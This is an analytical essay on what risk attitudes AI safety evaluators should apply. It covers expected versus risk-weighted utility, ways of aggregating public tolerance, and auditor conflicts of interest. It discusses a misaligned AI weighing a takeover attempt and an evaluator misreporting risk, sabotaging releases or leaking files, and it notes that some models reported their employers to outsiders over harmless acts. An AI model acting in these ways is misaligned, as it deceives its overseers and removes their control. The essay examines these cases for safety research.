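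Forced choices can also create exchange rates between harms that the model doesn't otherwise have. A model with no settled view must still choose an answer, and a fitted formula will turn its choices into a weight. One check is whether the weights are consistent. If an evaluator treats one dangerous answer as being as bad as 20 deceptions, and one deception as being as bad as 10 refusals, it should treat a dangerous answer as being as bad as about 200 refusals. If a direct question gives 30 instead, at least one of the figures depends more on the question than on any general ranking of harms. Rewording the choices and asking for reasons would provide further checks, though reasoning did not eliminate the position bias in Buchanan and Foster's small models.

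Even if a model's exchange rate between harms passes every check, the choices it describes may be indefensible. A model could consistently count harm to people who speak one language half as much as harm to everyone else. Better measurement would make that bias easier to find.

### From bets to release decisions

A model that is cautious with money may not be cautious about releasing AI systems, because the safer option is usually obvious in a lottery but often unclear in a release decision. An evaluator that thinks mainly about misuse will see withholding as the safe choice. One that thinks, as Bostrom does, about the people who will die before better medicine arrives may see waiting as a gamble too. These evaluators could have the same β and still make opposite recommendations. Even in the hospital task, the safer option can be unclear, since giving one patient a higher priority can delay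 treatment for another.

Applying risk attitudes measured on small bets to catastrophes is harder than the mathematics makes it look. Song and colleagues described risk attitudes with the same kind of curvature that Jones used to calculate an acceptable risk of extinction, so someone could measure a model's curvature on small lotteries and put it into Jones's formula. But if rewording the lotteries changed the measured curvature as much as it changed the smaller Llama model's β, the extinction risk the model appeared to accept would depend partly on the prompt's layout.

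These studies also used much higher probabilities than those at issue in catastrophes. The riskier lotteries in Song and colleagues' surveys mostly offered at least a 10% chance of the larger prize, and the game-show question that Wang and colleagues used went down to 5%. For catastrophes, the dispute may be over whether to accept a 1% chance, 0.1% or far less. A model can choose sensibly between a 20% and a 40% chance of losing money but treat every probability below 1% as zero, or as equally alarming.

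None of these experiments tested what probability of catastrophe an AI evaluator would accept when deciding whether to release another system. The closest was a test by Dhoot and colleagues with astronomically large stakes, but it involved payoffs rather than judgments about whether a system was safe. Sun and colleagues came closer to the right method by separating the danger a model reported from the decision it made, but they applied it to decisions about drones, patients and investments.

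A direct test could apply the same method to safety reports. Researchers would give an evaluator the same report many times, changing only the stated probability that the model will cause a specified catastrophe, from 10% down to one in a million. The evaluator's decision threshold is the probability at which it switches from withholding the model to releasing it. An evaluator might be as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was with its patients, switching at 20% however the report was worded, yet few people would want it to judge the risk of human extinction. If it was minimising expected harm, that threshold would mean it treated a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm.

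The researchers should also test whether the evaluator follows a risk threshold it is given. Alloula and colleagues found that graders often keep their own definition of safety when given another, and an evaluator might do the same with risk tolerance. If the instructions set the threshold at 1% and the evaluator withholds models with a stated risk of 0.5%, it may be overriding the instruction, or it may not accept the stated probability. Asking for its own risk estimate before its recommendation would help distinguish the two.

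## Whose attitude to risk an AI evaluator should act on

Even if an AI evaluator reliably followed any risk attitude it was given, people would still have to choose which one to give it. The developer that runs the evaluator, the people who use the finished model and the general public may all want different levels of caution. Even one person's level of caution can vary, because many people treat a single gamble very differently from a long series of the same gamble.

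### One gamble or a hundred

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a bet that pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads and loses $750 if it lands tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept 100 of them. A single bet gains $125 on average but loses half the time, while 100 bets have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall.

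Refusing a single bet and accepting 100 of them can each seem sensible, but the two choices are hard to reconcile under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which holds that people should maximise the probability-weighted average of utility. Suppose a woman would refuse a single bet however much she had already won or lost. After 99 bets she would refuse the hundredth, so she should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning she should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. To be consistent, she must become more willing to take one bet or less willing to take 100, and the theory does not determine which. The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a puzzle of this kind in 1963.

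Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the example of an automated rescue centre to explain why attitudes to risk matter for the design of AI systems. The centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team would certainly save one person. At the other, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The risky rescue saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the certain one, and she considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

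Suppose a designer must make the same choice in 100 independent cases like this at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average. The risky choice has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so a designer who insisted on the certain rescue would almost certainly let more people die.

Thoma does not call this inconsistent, because different people face the two choices. A human coordinator might make such a decision once in a career, while the designer of an automated centre makes all of them together. The right design therefore depends on whose moral proxy the system is, meaning on whose behalf it makes morally significant choices. A system that stands in for the individual coordinator may be cautious, but one that stands in for the designer or a regulator should be risk-neutral, choosing the best average result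 however widely the results vary.

There are good arguments for acting on users' attitudes to risk and for acting on designers'. Reasonable people differ in these attitudes, so a company or government that respects their differences might let each user choose a setting. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they would never have made. But designers control thousands of decisions at once, and luck partly determines which user's system meets a fatal emergency. Thoma leaves the choice open but argues that a design cannot satisfy both. Cautious self-driving cars could cause more deaths in total, and risk-neutral rescue systems would sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain.

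Many developers have in effect already chosen the designer's perspective, since the standard approach is to build systems that maximise an expected score. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest models also tend towards risk neutrality, though Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 are more cautious.

An AI evaluator is usually closer to the designer's case than to the coordinator's, because it applies one policy, set by somebody else, to every answer or model it judges. If a model grader checks a million routine requests, extra caution on each one would cause a lot of avoidable harm in total without making that total noticeably more predictable.

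### Ten thousand verdicts

Averages are a good guide when gains in some cases can make up for losses in others, but no later gain can make up for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Small risks also add up over many approvals, as they did over the chain of ten assessments. If each approval carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of such a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% after 100 approvals, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. To keep the total below 1% over 10,000 approvals, the evaluator could accept only about a 1 in a million chance each time. A risk tolerance for a single verdict therefore means little unless the number of verdicts is also specified. A company that released ten models a year would take 1,000 years to make 10,000 release decisions, but an AI system that approves other agents' actions could make that many decisions in a day.

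People's intuitions here are the opposite of those about the coin bets. Many would accept one approval with a 1 in 10,000 risk but be horrified by the whole series. Yet if each approval brings the same benefit and the catastrophe stays equally bad, an expected-value calculation that favors one approval also favors the series. Someone who finds the series' 63% risk intolerable should therefore ask whether they accepted 1 in 10,000 too easily, perhaps because it sounded negligible. Considering the whole set tends to make people more willing to risk losses they can recover from and less willing to risk those they cannot.

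Thoma's calculations and the 63% figure both assume that the cases are independent. But copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, every outcome depends on one shared blind spot, so either all 10,000 approvals are disastrous or none is. If the chance of that blind spot is 1 in 10,000, the chance of any catastrophe is also only 1 in 10,000.

For extinction, which can happen only once, shared errors of this kind are better than independent ones. Shared errors are more worrying for disasters that can happen many times, such as a serious leak of medical records. Both kinds of error cause an average of one disaster over 10,000 approvals. Independent errors would almost never cause more than five, but the shared blind spot, if it existed, would cause 10,000 at once.

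Shared errors also weaken the argument for risk neutrality. Suppose the 100 risky rescues all depend on the same faulty map, so that the centre has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and otherwise saves nobody. The designer now faces the coordinator's original choice on a larger scale, and it again seems reasonable to prefer saving 100 people for certain.

Most real errors probably fall between these extremes. If the correlation between any two verdicts is ρ (0 for independent verdicts and 1 for identical ones), the average of n verdicts varies as much as the average of

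n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 verdicts are worth only about 10 independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.01, they are worth about 99. A developer that relies on large numbers to smooth out its evaluator's mistakes may therefore have far less protection than it thinks.

Second opinions have the same problem. If an evaluator misses 1% of dangerous models, adding another that also misses 1% reduces the misses to 0.01% if their errors are independent, but leaves them at 1% if their errors are identical. Developers can test for shared errors by giving both evaluators the same 1,000 planted dangerous cases. If each misses 10 and their errors are independent, they should have almost no misses in common. If they miss eight of the same cases, the second evaluator catches only two of the ten the first missed.

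### When everyone bears the risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote mainly about AI agents that act for individual users. In one of their examples, Nate and Kate agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the dull restaurant. An AI assistant would therefore need more information than their tastes and the probabilities to decide what to do for each of them.

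The report compares two ways to design such an assistant. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a good personal assistant would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or limits the attitude to risk, and the user decides whether to use the tool. Which is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if her caution was only a way of protecting her money, but she has lost something despite the profit if she also cares about what risks other people take on her behalf.

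Developers can also combine the two designs. They could copy the user's attitude but rule out reckless settings, start from a default that users can adjust slightly, or offer a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues model the menu on retirement funds. They cite figures from the broker Charles Schwab showing that $10,000 invested in a hypothetical conservative portfolio from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000, with a largest loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have grown to about $892,000 but lost 44% at one point. Investors can compare the growth and losses before choosing a portfolio.

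Neither design works well for an AI evaluator whose mistakes could harm everyone. The evaluator's user is normally the developer, so a proxy agent would copy the risk attitude of a company that gets an unusually large share of the benefits. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 999 times as bad for society as withholding a safe one. A model should then be withheld if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. If the developer would receive 10% of the benefit from a safe release but suffer only 0.1% of the harm from a dangerous one, releasing a dangerous model is only about 10 times as bad for the developer as withholding a safe one. The developer's own threshold is then about 9%, even if it is no more reckless than anyone else.

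Letting people follow their own attitudes to risk, which Thoma considers a promising way to respect disagreement, is possible only when the risks are separate. Two neighbours can invest in funds with different levels of risk, but they cannot choose different chances of human extinction. A decision about a shared catastrophe applies to everyone, including people who never consented.

If developers set the attitude to risk instead, a few companies decide for everyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agentic AI could shift decisions from millions of people to a handful of firms, with little democratic oversight. They still argue that developers' own risk attitudes deserve some weight, because developers are partly responsible for what their systems do. OpenAI funded the report, which does not make this argument wrong. But the argument is more convincing for restaurant bookings than for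 safety verdicts. Responsibility for possible harm gives a developer a good reason to withhold a model it finds too risky, even if others would accept the danger, but no right to impose a risk that others would refuse.

### A formula for caution

Expected utility theory usually explains caution about money by the curvature of utility. That explanation does not work for the rescue centre, since the third life saved matters as much as the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows for caution even when every unit counts equally. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls its central quantity risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, it is

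worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the chooser is cautious, because the possibility of doing better counts for less than its probability.

For example, suppose someone can have 85 for certain or take a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing, with all the amounts measured in utility. The gamble is worth 90 on average. With r(p) = p², it is worth only

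0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81

so the chooser takes the sure 85, although its average is lower.

When there are more than two outcomes, each improvement on the worst one counts according to the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's example is a job at a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The average is 4.01, slightly better than a dull but stable job worth 4. For the cautious chooser, the start-up is worth

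1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) = 3.10

and the stable job is clearly better.

The same formula can set a decision threshold for releasing a model. Suppose withholding is worth 0, a safe release 1 and a dangerous release −999. Someone who maximises the average should release the model if the risk is below 0.1%. For someone with r(p) = p², the limit is about 0.05%, because squaring a probability close to 1 roughly doubles the weight of the small chance that things go wrong. If the risk is 0.07%, the first person should release the model and the second should withhold it, even though they agree about the evidence and about how bad each outcome would be.

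### Choosing for people who have not been asked

An evaluator acting for humanity would not know most people's risk functions. Buchak introduces such cases with the example of an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should use ice if you have to choose for him and don't know what he would want.

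Her general principle is to assume that the other person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless you know his actual attitude, in which case you should follow that. She does not apply this principle to ordinary tastes. If you don't know which ice cream someone prefers, you might buy chocolate because most people like it. But knowing that most people would take a risk does not justify taking it for someone who may belong to a sizeable minority that would refuse.

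The words "within reason" exclude some very cautious attitudes. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but Buchak thinks she gives too much weight to the worst case. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak sets the limit at caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half. Someone at that limit would take an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible gain was more than five times the possible loss.

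This limit has a surprisingly small effect on the release example. If the risk function has the form r(p) = pᵏ, giving the worse half five times the weight requires k to be about 2.6, which lowers the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.04%. By comparison, making the dangerous release ten times as bad would lower it from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the result depends on the shape of the function. Another function could treat even chances in the same way, and so stay within Buchak's limit, but give far more weight to a 0.1% chance of disaster.

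Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak overlooks the gains people miss because of caution. If a financial planner is more cautious than her client, he is less likely to lose his savings but also less likely to become rich. He can complain that she deprived him of a chance he wanted. The assumption that missed gains matter less than losses is itself cautious, so it cannot be a neutral reason for caution. The sick people whom Bostrom expects to favour an earlier launch could make the same complaint about a cautious evaluator.

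It can also be unclear which option is the cautious one. Mogensen describes an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who points out that humanity's survival is itself a gamble. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being so full of suffering that it is worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival is worth 20 on average. With r(p) = p², it is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28, so the cautious chooser would prefer extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a warning against setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of risk and accepting whatever they imply, not as a reason to seek extinction. An evaluator told only to "be cautious" could reach conclusions that hardly any cautious person would accept.

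Mogensen's own objection concerns groups. Suppose two people both have the risk function r(p) = p². One policy gives each of them 45 for certain. Under the other, a coin toss decides which of them gets 100 and which gets nothing. Each person values the coin toss at 25, so both prefer the first policy. But the coin toss always produces a total of 100, while the first policy produces only 90. An evaluator that adds up everyone's welfare before it considers risk would choose the coin toss, which neither person wants. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires first working out what each person's prospects are worth to that person, then adding those values together.

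Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, makes a related criticism of Buchak's wider theory of justice. Buchak asks what rules cautious people would choose for society without knowing their place in it, and concludes that the interests of the worse off should count for more. Nebel argues that this method can recommend policies that every rational individual would reject, and even policies that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects Buchak's assumption that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

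The conflict between individual and total welfare disappears when everyone shares the same fate, because total welfare then rises and falls with each person's prospects. People alive today are roughly in that position if AI might kill them all. But extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. Mogensen argues that a person's prospects are undefined if she might never be born, so nobody can apply her risk attitude to them. An evaluator could use existing people's attitudes to judge the danger to them, but it would need another reason to give weight to people who might come later.

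### Combining different tolerances

Even with a perfect record of everyone's attitudes, a single limit on risk would depend on the rule used to combine them. For example, a rule would be needed if five people agreed about the benefits of a release but the highest risks of catastrophe they would accept were 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Most cautious view | 0.0001% |
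| Most cautious view, if 0.0001% is unreasonable | 0.01% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Average | 2.2% |

The average depends almost entirely on the boldest person. If that person claimed to accept a 100% risk, the average would rise to 20%, so averaging rewards exaggeration. The same exaggeration would not change the median, because the middle person would still be in the middle. The median would also beat any other limit in a vote if everyone preferred the limit closer to their own. But two of the five people would face a risk they had refused, and the median would be the same whether they thought that risk slightly too high or a thousand times too high.

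Using the most cautious reasonable view protects that minority. It also gives great power to whoever decides which views are reasonable, because that decision changes the limit in the table by a factor of 100. Without a cutoff for reasonableness, the limit would depend on how many people were asked, since the strictest of a million people is likely to be much stricter than the strictest of five. A company could also claim extreme caution to block a competitor.

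As a compromise, Pettigrew suggests averaging people's risk functions but giving the more cautious ones extra weight. Suppose half of a group is risk-neutral and the other half uses r(p) = p². For the earlier gamble with a 90% chance of 100, a simple average of their functions gives 85.5, so the group narrowly prefers the gamble to a sure 85. If the cautious half counts double, the gamble is worth 84 and the group takes the sure option. This avoids giving one person a veto, but somebody must still decide how much extra weight to give the cautious functions.

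A vote or a citizens' panel would let the people who bear the risk take part in the decision. A panel of randomly chosen people could spend several days questioning experts, which most voters have no time to do. But because the panel is small, its majority could differ from the public's. If 55% of the public would reject a proposed limit after the same discussion, a panel of 100 would have about a 13% chance of a majority in favour.

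What the panel votes on matters too. Suppose three members are considering a release.

| Member | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5% | 0.1% | Withhold |
| Ben | 0.5% | 1% | Release |
| Chloe | 2% | 1% | Withhold |

The panel votes two to one to withhold the model. But if its members vote separately on how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable, a majority puts the risk at 0.5% and a majority would accept 1%, so they should release it. When an evaluator or a group of experts has already estimated the risk, it makes more sense to ask the panel only what risk is acceptable, because the public has a strong claim to decide what dangers it will live with but no special knowledge of how likely a model is to scheme.

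Surveys could reach far more people than a panel, but they would need to ask how much risk people would accept. Asking how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe measures the risk people expect, which may be very different. Two people might both expect a 5% risk, but one would accept 10% in return for the benefits and the other no more than 0.01%. A useful survey would also describe the benefits, who would receive them, and what would happen if developers waited.

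A survey of attitudes to risk should also ask about more than one release. From 2016 to 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website collected people's views on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. Thoma objects that such questions present a single choice with no uncertainty, while designers decide thousands of uncertain cases at once. Similarly, people might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm from one approval without realising that 10,000 such approvals, if their risks are independent, carry a 63% chance of at least one harm. Researchers could ask about both figures and let respondents revise their answers if they conflict.

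Questions about small sums of money are a poor substitute for asking people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for better medicine or greater wealth. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment with lotteries in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions. They also cite a study of farmers in India, some of whom faced gambles worth more than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were cautious, and they became more so as the stakes rose. Neither study shows what chance of catastrophe its participants would have accepted.

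Public authorities have a practical advantage over panels and surveys because they can enforce a limit on every developer. If ten developers each accept an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, their combined risk is about 1% a year, so an authority could set a limit for the total and divide it among them. In democracies, voters can also remove a government that accepts too much risk, which they cannot do with a company's board.

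An authority could sensibly set the limit in advance, after a panel had considered it and published a recommendation with reasons. The authority might still favour an industry that brings in jobs and tax revenue, but the published recommendation would make that easier to detect. The harder problem is that a national authority answers only to its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a limit that every American accepted would expose the other 96% to a risk they had not chosen. An international body could represent more of them, but governments would have to agree on how to combine their citizens' tolerances, and would again face the choice between the median and the most cautious reasonable view, this time among states.

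## What an AI evaluator must value and what it should leave to people

An AI evaluator may have to report before anyone has agreed on a limit for acceptable risk, or under a limit that most people would consider reckless. It could apply any limit it is given, estimate what the people at risk would accept, or rely on its own moral judgment. These approaches can lead to different recommendations from the same risk estimate.

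### One release, judged three ways

Suppose a developer will release a new model if the probability that it causes a catastrophe is below 5%. The developer's AI evaluator estimates 3%, and a rival is three months behind with a similar model. All numbers in this example are invented.

An evaluator that applies the developer's tolerance recommends release. Anyone can check its reasoning, and if the limit was wrong, everyone knows the developer chose it. The rival doesn't affect the recommendation, because the limit concerns only this model. But the evaluator would also approve a 40% risk for a developer whose limit was 50%, and it would approve one 3% risk after another unless somebody had capped the total risk.

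An evaluator that estimates what the public would accept resembles the proxy agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, which represent a single user. It might recommend withholding the model if surveys suggested that 80% of people would refuse any risk above 1%. But those people were probably comparing the risk with safety, and here the alternative may be the rival's model. Suppose that model has a 6% risk. If releasing first would make the rival give up, it would replace a 6% risk with a 3% one, which many people might accept. If the rival would go ahead anyway, releasing first would raise the total risk from 6% to about 9%. A close rival is therefore a reason to release only if the release would stop the rival or make its model safer. Whether it would is a factual question, and a developer in a hurry is likely to answer it optimistically.

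A prediction that people would consent is also weaker than their actual consent. People can correct a prediction about their views only if they see it, so an evaluator that relies on such predictions should publish them and let researchers ask people whether they are accurate.

An evaluator that uses its own moral judgment might withhold the model because a 3% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Or it might count, as Bostrom does, the people who will die before better medicine arrives, and release the model. Thoughtful people hold both views. The evaluator's view would depend on its training, and its developers may never have meant to settle the question.

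The best argument for letting an AI evaluator decide what risk is acceptable is that it offers some protection from a reckless developer. We would not admire a safety engineer who approved anything below the risk limit her manager gave her. But an engineer works among colleagues who disagree with her, and a professional body can take away her licence. If thousands of copies of one evaluator decided for themselves what risk was acceptable, a single training run could set the risk tolerance for everyone.

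The three approaches are compatible if each affects a different part of the report. For example, the evaluator could report a risk of 3%, which is within the developer's limit of 5%. It could add that most of the public would probably refuse any risk above 1%, and explain why it considers the developer's limit too high. Neither its prediction about the public nor its own opinion should change the 3% risk estimate.

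### Values the job requires

Even an evaluator that only applies other people's limits needs its own values, because it chooses tests, classifies doubtful results and decides what to mention.

Above all, an AI evaluator needs to be honest and well calibrated. If it considered the 5% limit reckless, it could stop the release by reporting a 6% risk when its real estimate was lower. But a developer that found out would start halving the evaluator's estimates, and would then release a later model with a true risk of 8%, because half of that is under the limit. Another evaluator, equally well-meaning, might understate the risk out of concern for sick people the model could help. Readers would then have to guess each evaluator's values before they could use its estimates.

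Honesty covers omissions too. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from surgery. Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive for life, so the high oxygen levels routine under general anaesthetic may cause fatal damage years later. Past bleomycin treatment can be hard to find in a long medical record, and a summary that omits it could lead to the patient's death without containing a false statement. The paper reports that checking a model's output for omissions still requires comparing it with the source by hand. People who rely on an AI evaluator's summary because they have no time to read the source will miss such omissions, so they need the evaluator to report, without being asked, anything that might change their decision.

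Impartial concern for everyone who bears the risk matters mostly when an evaluator decides what to investigate. Suppose it has 1,000 hours to investigate two dangers: fraud against the developer's customers, and attacks on water supplies in countries where the developer sells nothing. If it cares only about customers, it may spend 950 hours on fraud and find little evidence of danger to water supplies because it hardly searched. Every result in its report could be accurate, and the 3% figure would still leave out the risk to strangers. Impartial people still disagree about how many small harms equal a large one and how to count people who do not exist yet, so the evaluator should not settle those questions on its own.

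The evaluator should also give weight to irreversible loss, especially where its instructions are silent. In the example, suppose that another three weeks of testing would expose a dangerous model half the time and never condemn a safe one. If the model passed, its risk would fall from 3% to

(0.03 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97)

or about 1.5%. The developer could still release it after three weeks, but it could not undo a catastrophe. An evaluator that ignored this difference would report that the model had passed and never mention what a short delay could buy. The delay has permanent costs too if people die waiting for something the model would have provided. The evaluator should therefore describe the option and its price, and leave the choice to people.

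Finally, an evaluator needs to respect legitimate authority and be ready to object openly. If it didn't respect that authority, it might sabotage a release or leak the developer's files when it disagreed with a limit. Some models that Anthropic tested with Petri reported their employers to outsiders over harmless acts, so a confident evaluator can be badly wrong about when to go to outsiders. But an evaluator that wasn't ready to object would simply approve whatever it was given. When it disagrees, it can put its objection in writing, send it to a board or regulator through a channel that everyone agreed on beforehand, and decline to sign. People can then ask someone else, whereas a false report would take the decision from them without their knowledge.

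Being able to give an AI evaluator instructions is not enough to make someone's authority over it legitimate. For example, if a manager tells the evaluator to delete an awkward result from a legally required report, the evaluator should refuse.

### No stake in the result

An AI evaluator should gain nothing from the success of its own model family or of the developer. Human evaluators have failed to meet this standard before. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that incentives can bias auditors' findings without outright dishonesty.

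AI evaluation now has the same problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the field's first embedded partnership, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm addressed the conflict in its press release. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff.

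Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

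Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist on conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the data scientist Joe Bak-Coleman says he thinks the checklist has large gaps, mainly because it covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic with the checklist answer "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR had disclosed the job talks, and Bak-Coleman links to that disclosure, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous four years.

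AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as its four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, or even that it still holds the stake. American heart specialists have a useful rule for such cases, which lets guideline panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

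Stricter rules would shrink a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how closely staff, funders and board members overlap among the dozen organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the standard. These ties give evaluators an incentive to be lenient, but they do not show that any particular finding was wrong.

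Independence also depends on what an evaluator may see and publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Apollo accepted terms from OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that give it more access but with conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can learn where information is missing.

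An AI model that evaluates its own developer is in some ways much less independent than a human auditor, because the developer can retrain it, even though it has no personal finances or friendships at stake. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, so a company's own model would fail that condition however honest it was. Claude Mythos 5's review of a risk report that covered Mythos 5 was useful as criticism, but it was not independent.

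Bias can also arise when evaluators have no preference about the result. Suppose a model's true risk is 6%, and each of five evaluators has an independent 30% chance of estimating it below the 5% limit. The chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A developer that can pick its evaluator after seeing the results can therefore usually find a favourable one, as bond issuers once did with rating agencies. The remedy is to name the evaluator before testing begins and publish every report it writes.

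Researchers can test an evaluator for bias towards its own model family by giving it the same evidence twice, once under its own family's name and once under a rival's. If its risk estimate rises from 3% to 5% with the rival's name, the evaluator is biased. Removing the names may not help, since a model might recognise the writing of other models in its family. The heart specialists' rule would suit a biased evaluator well. It could contribute arguments and evidence about models in its family, but its verdict on them would not count.

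### Cautious for itself, not for humanity

Some researchers would give AI systems a small stake on purpose. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a misaligned AI with a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it valued each extra dollar equally, people would have to promise it more than half of the world's resources to keep it from trying. They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest wage to a gamble on total control.

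They use the utility function

1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is the same attitude that Dhoot and colleagues tried to train into their models. However much wealth a successful rebellion brings, its utility cannot exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. Now suppose people offer the AI $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is then worth

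0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001

and the AI cooperates. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The method works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain a system that was nearly certain to win. The AI's risk aversion must also carry over from small bets to enormous ones. Thornley and MacAskill report encouraging early results from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026), in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. But no experiment has given a model a real opportunity to take over.

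An AI that is cautious about its own wealth may still take risks with other people's lives. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with her savings but takes large risks with the fund's money, because her employer designed her bonus to encourage them. An AI evaluator's pay could likewise determine how much danger it accepts.

Suppose the evaluator earns $200 for recommending that a model be withheld, $300 for recommending a release that turns out safe, and nothing for recommending one that turns out dangerous. With the utility function above, it would recommend release whenever the risk was below 9%. If the developer multiplied all the payments by ten, the evaluator would recommend release only when the risk was below about 1 in 500 million, even though the danger to everyone else would be the same.

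A flat fee that does not depend on the recommendation avoids this problem but gives the evaluator no financial reason to do good work. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until people can judge the work, auditing parts of it in depth, and having another AI argue against it. An evaluator's delayed payment could depend on how accurately it forecasts ordinary incidents, but not on its forecasts of extinction, because after an extinction no one could withhold the payment.

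Caution about human welfare can also cause problems. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI with this kind of risk aversion, if it cared only about welfare, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse, which is close to the conclusion Pettigrew offered as a warning.

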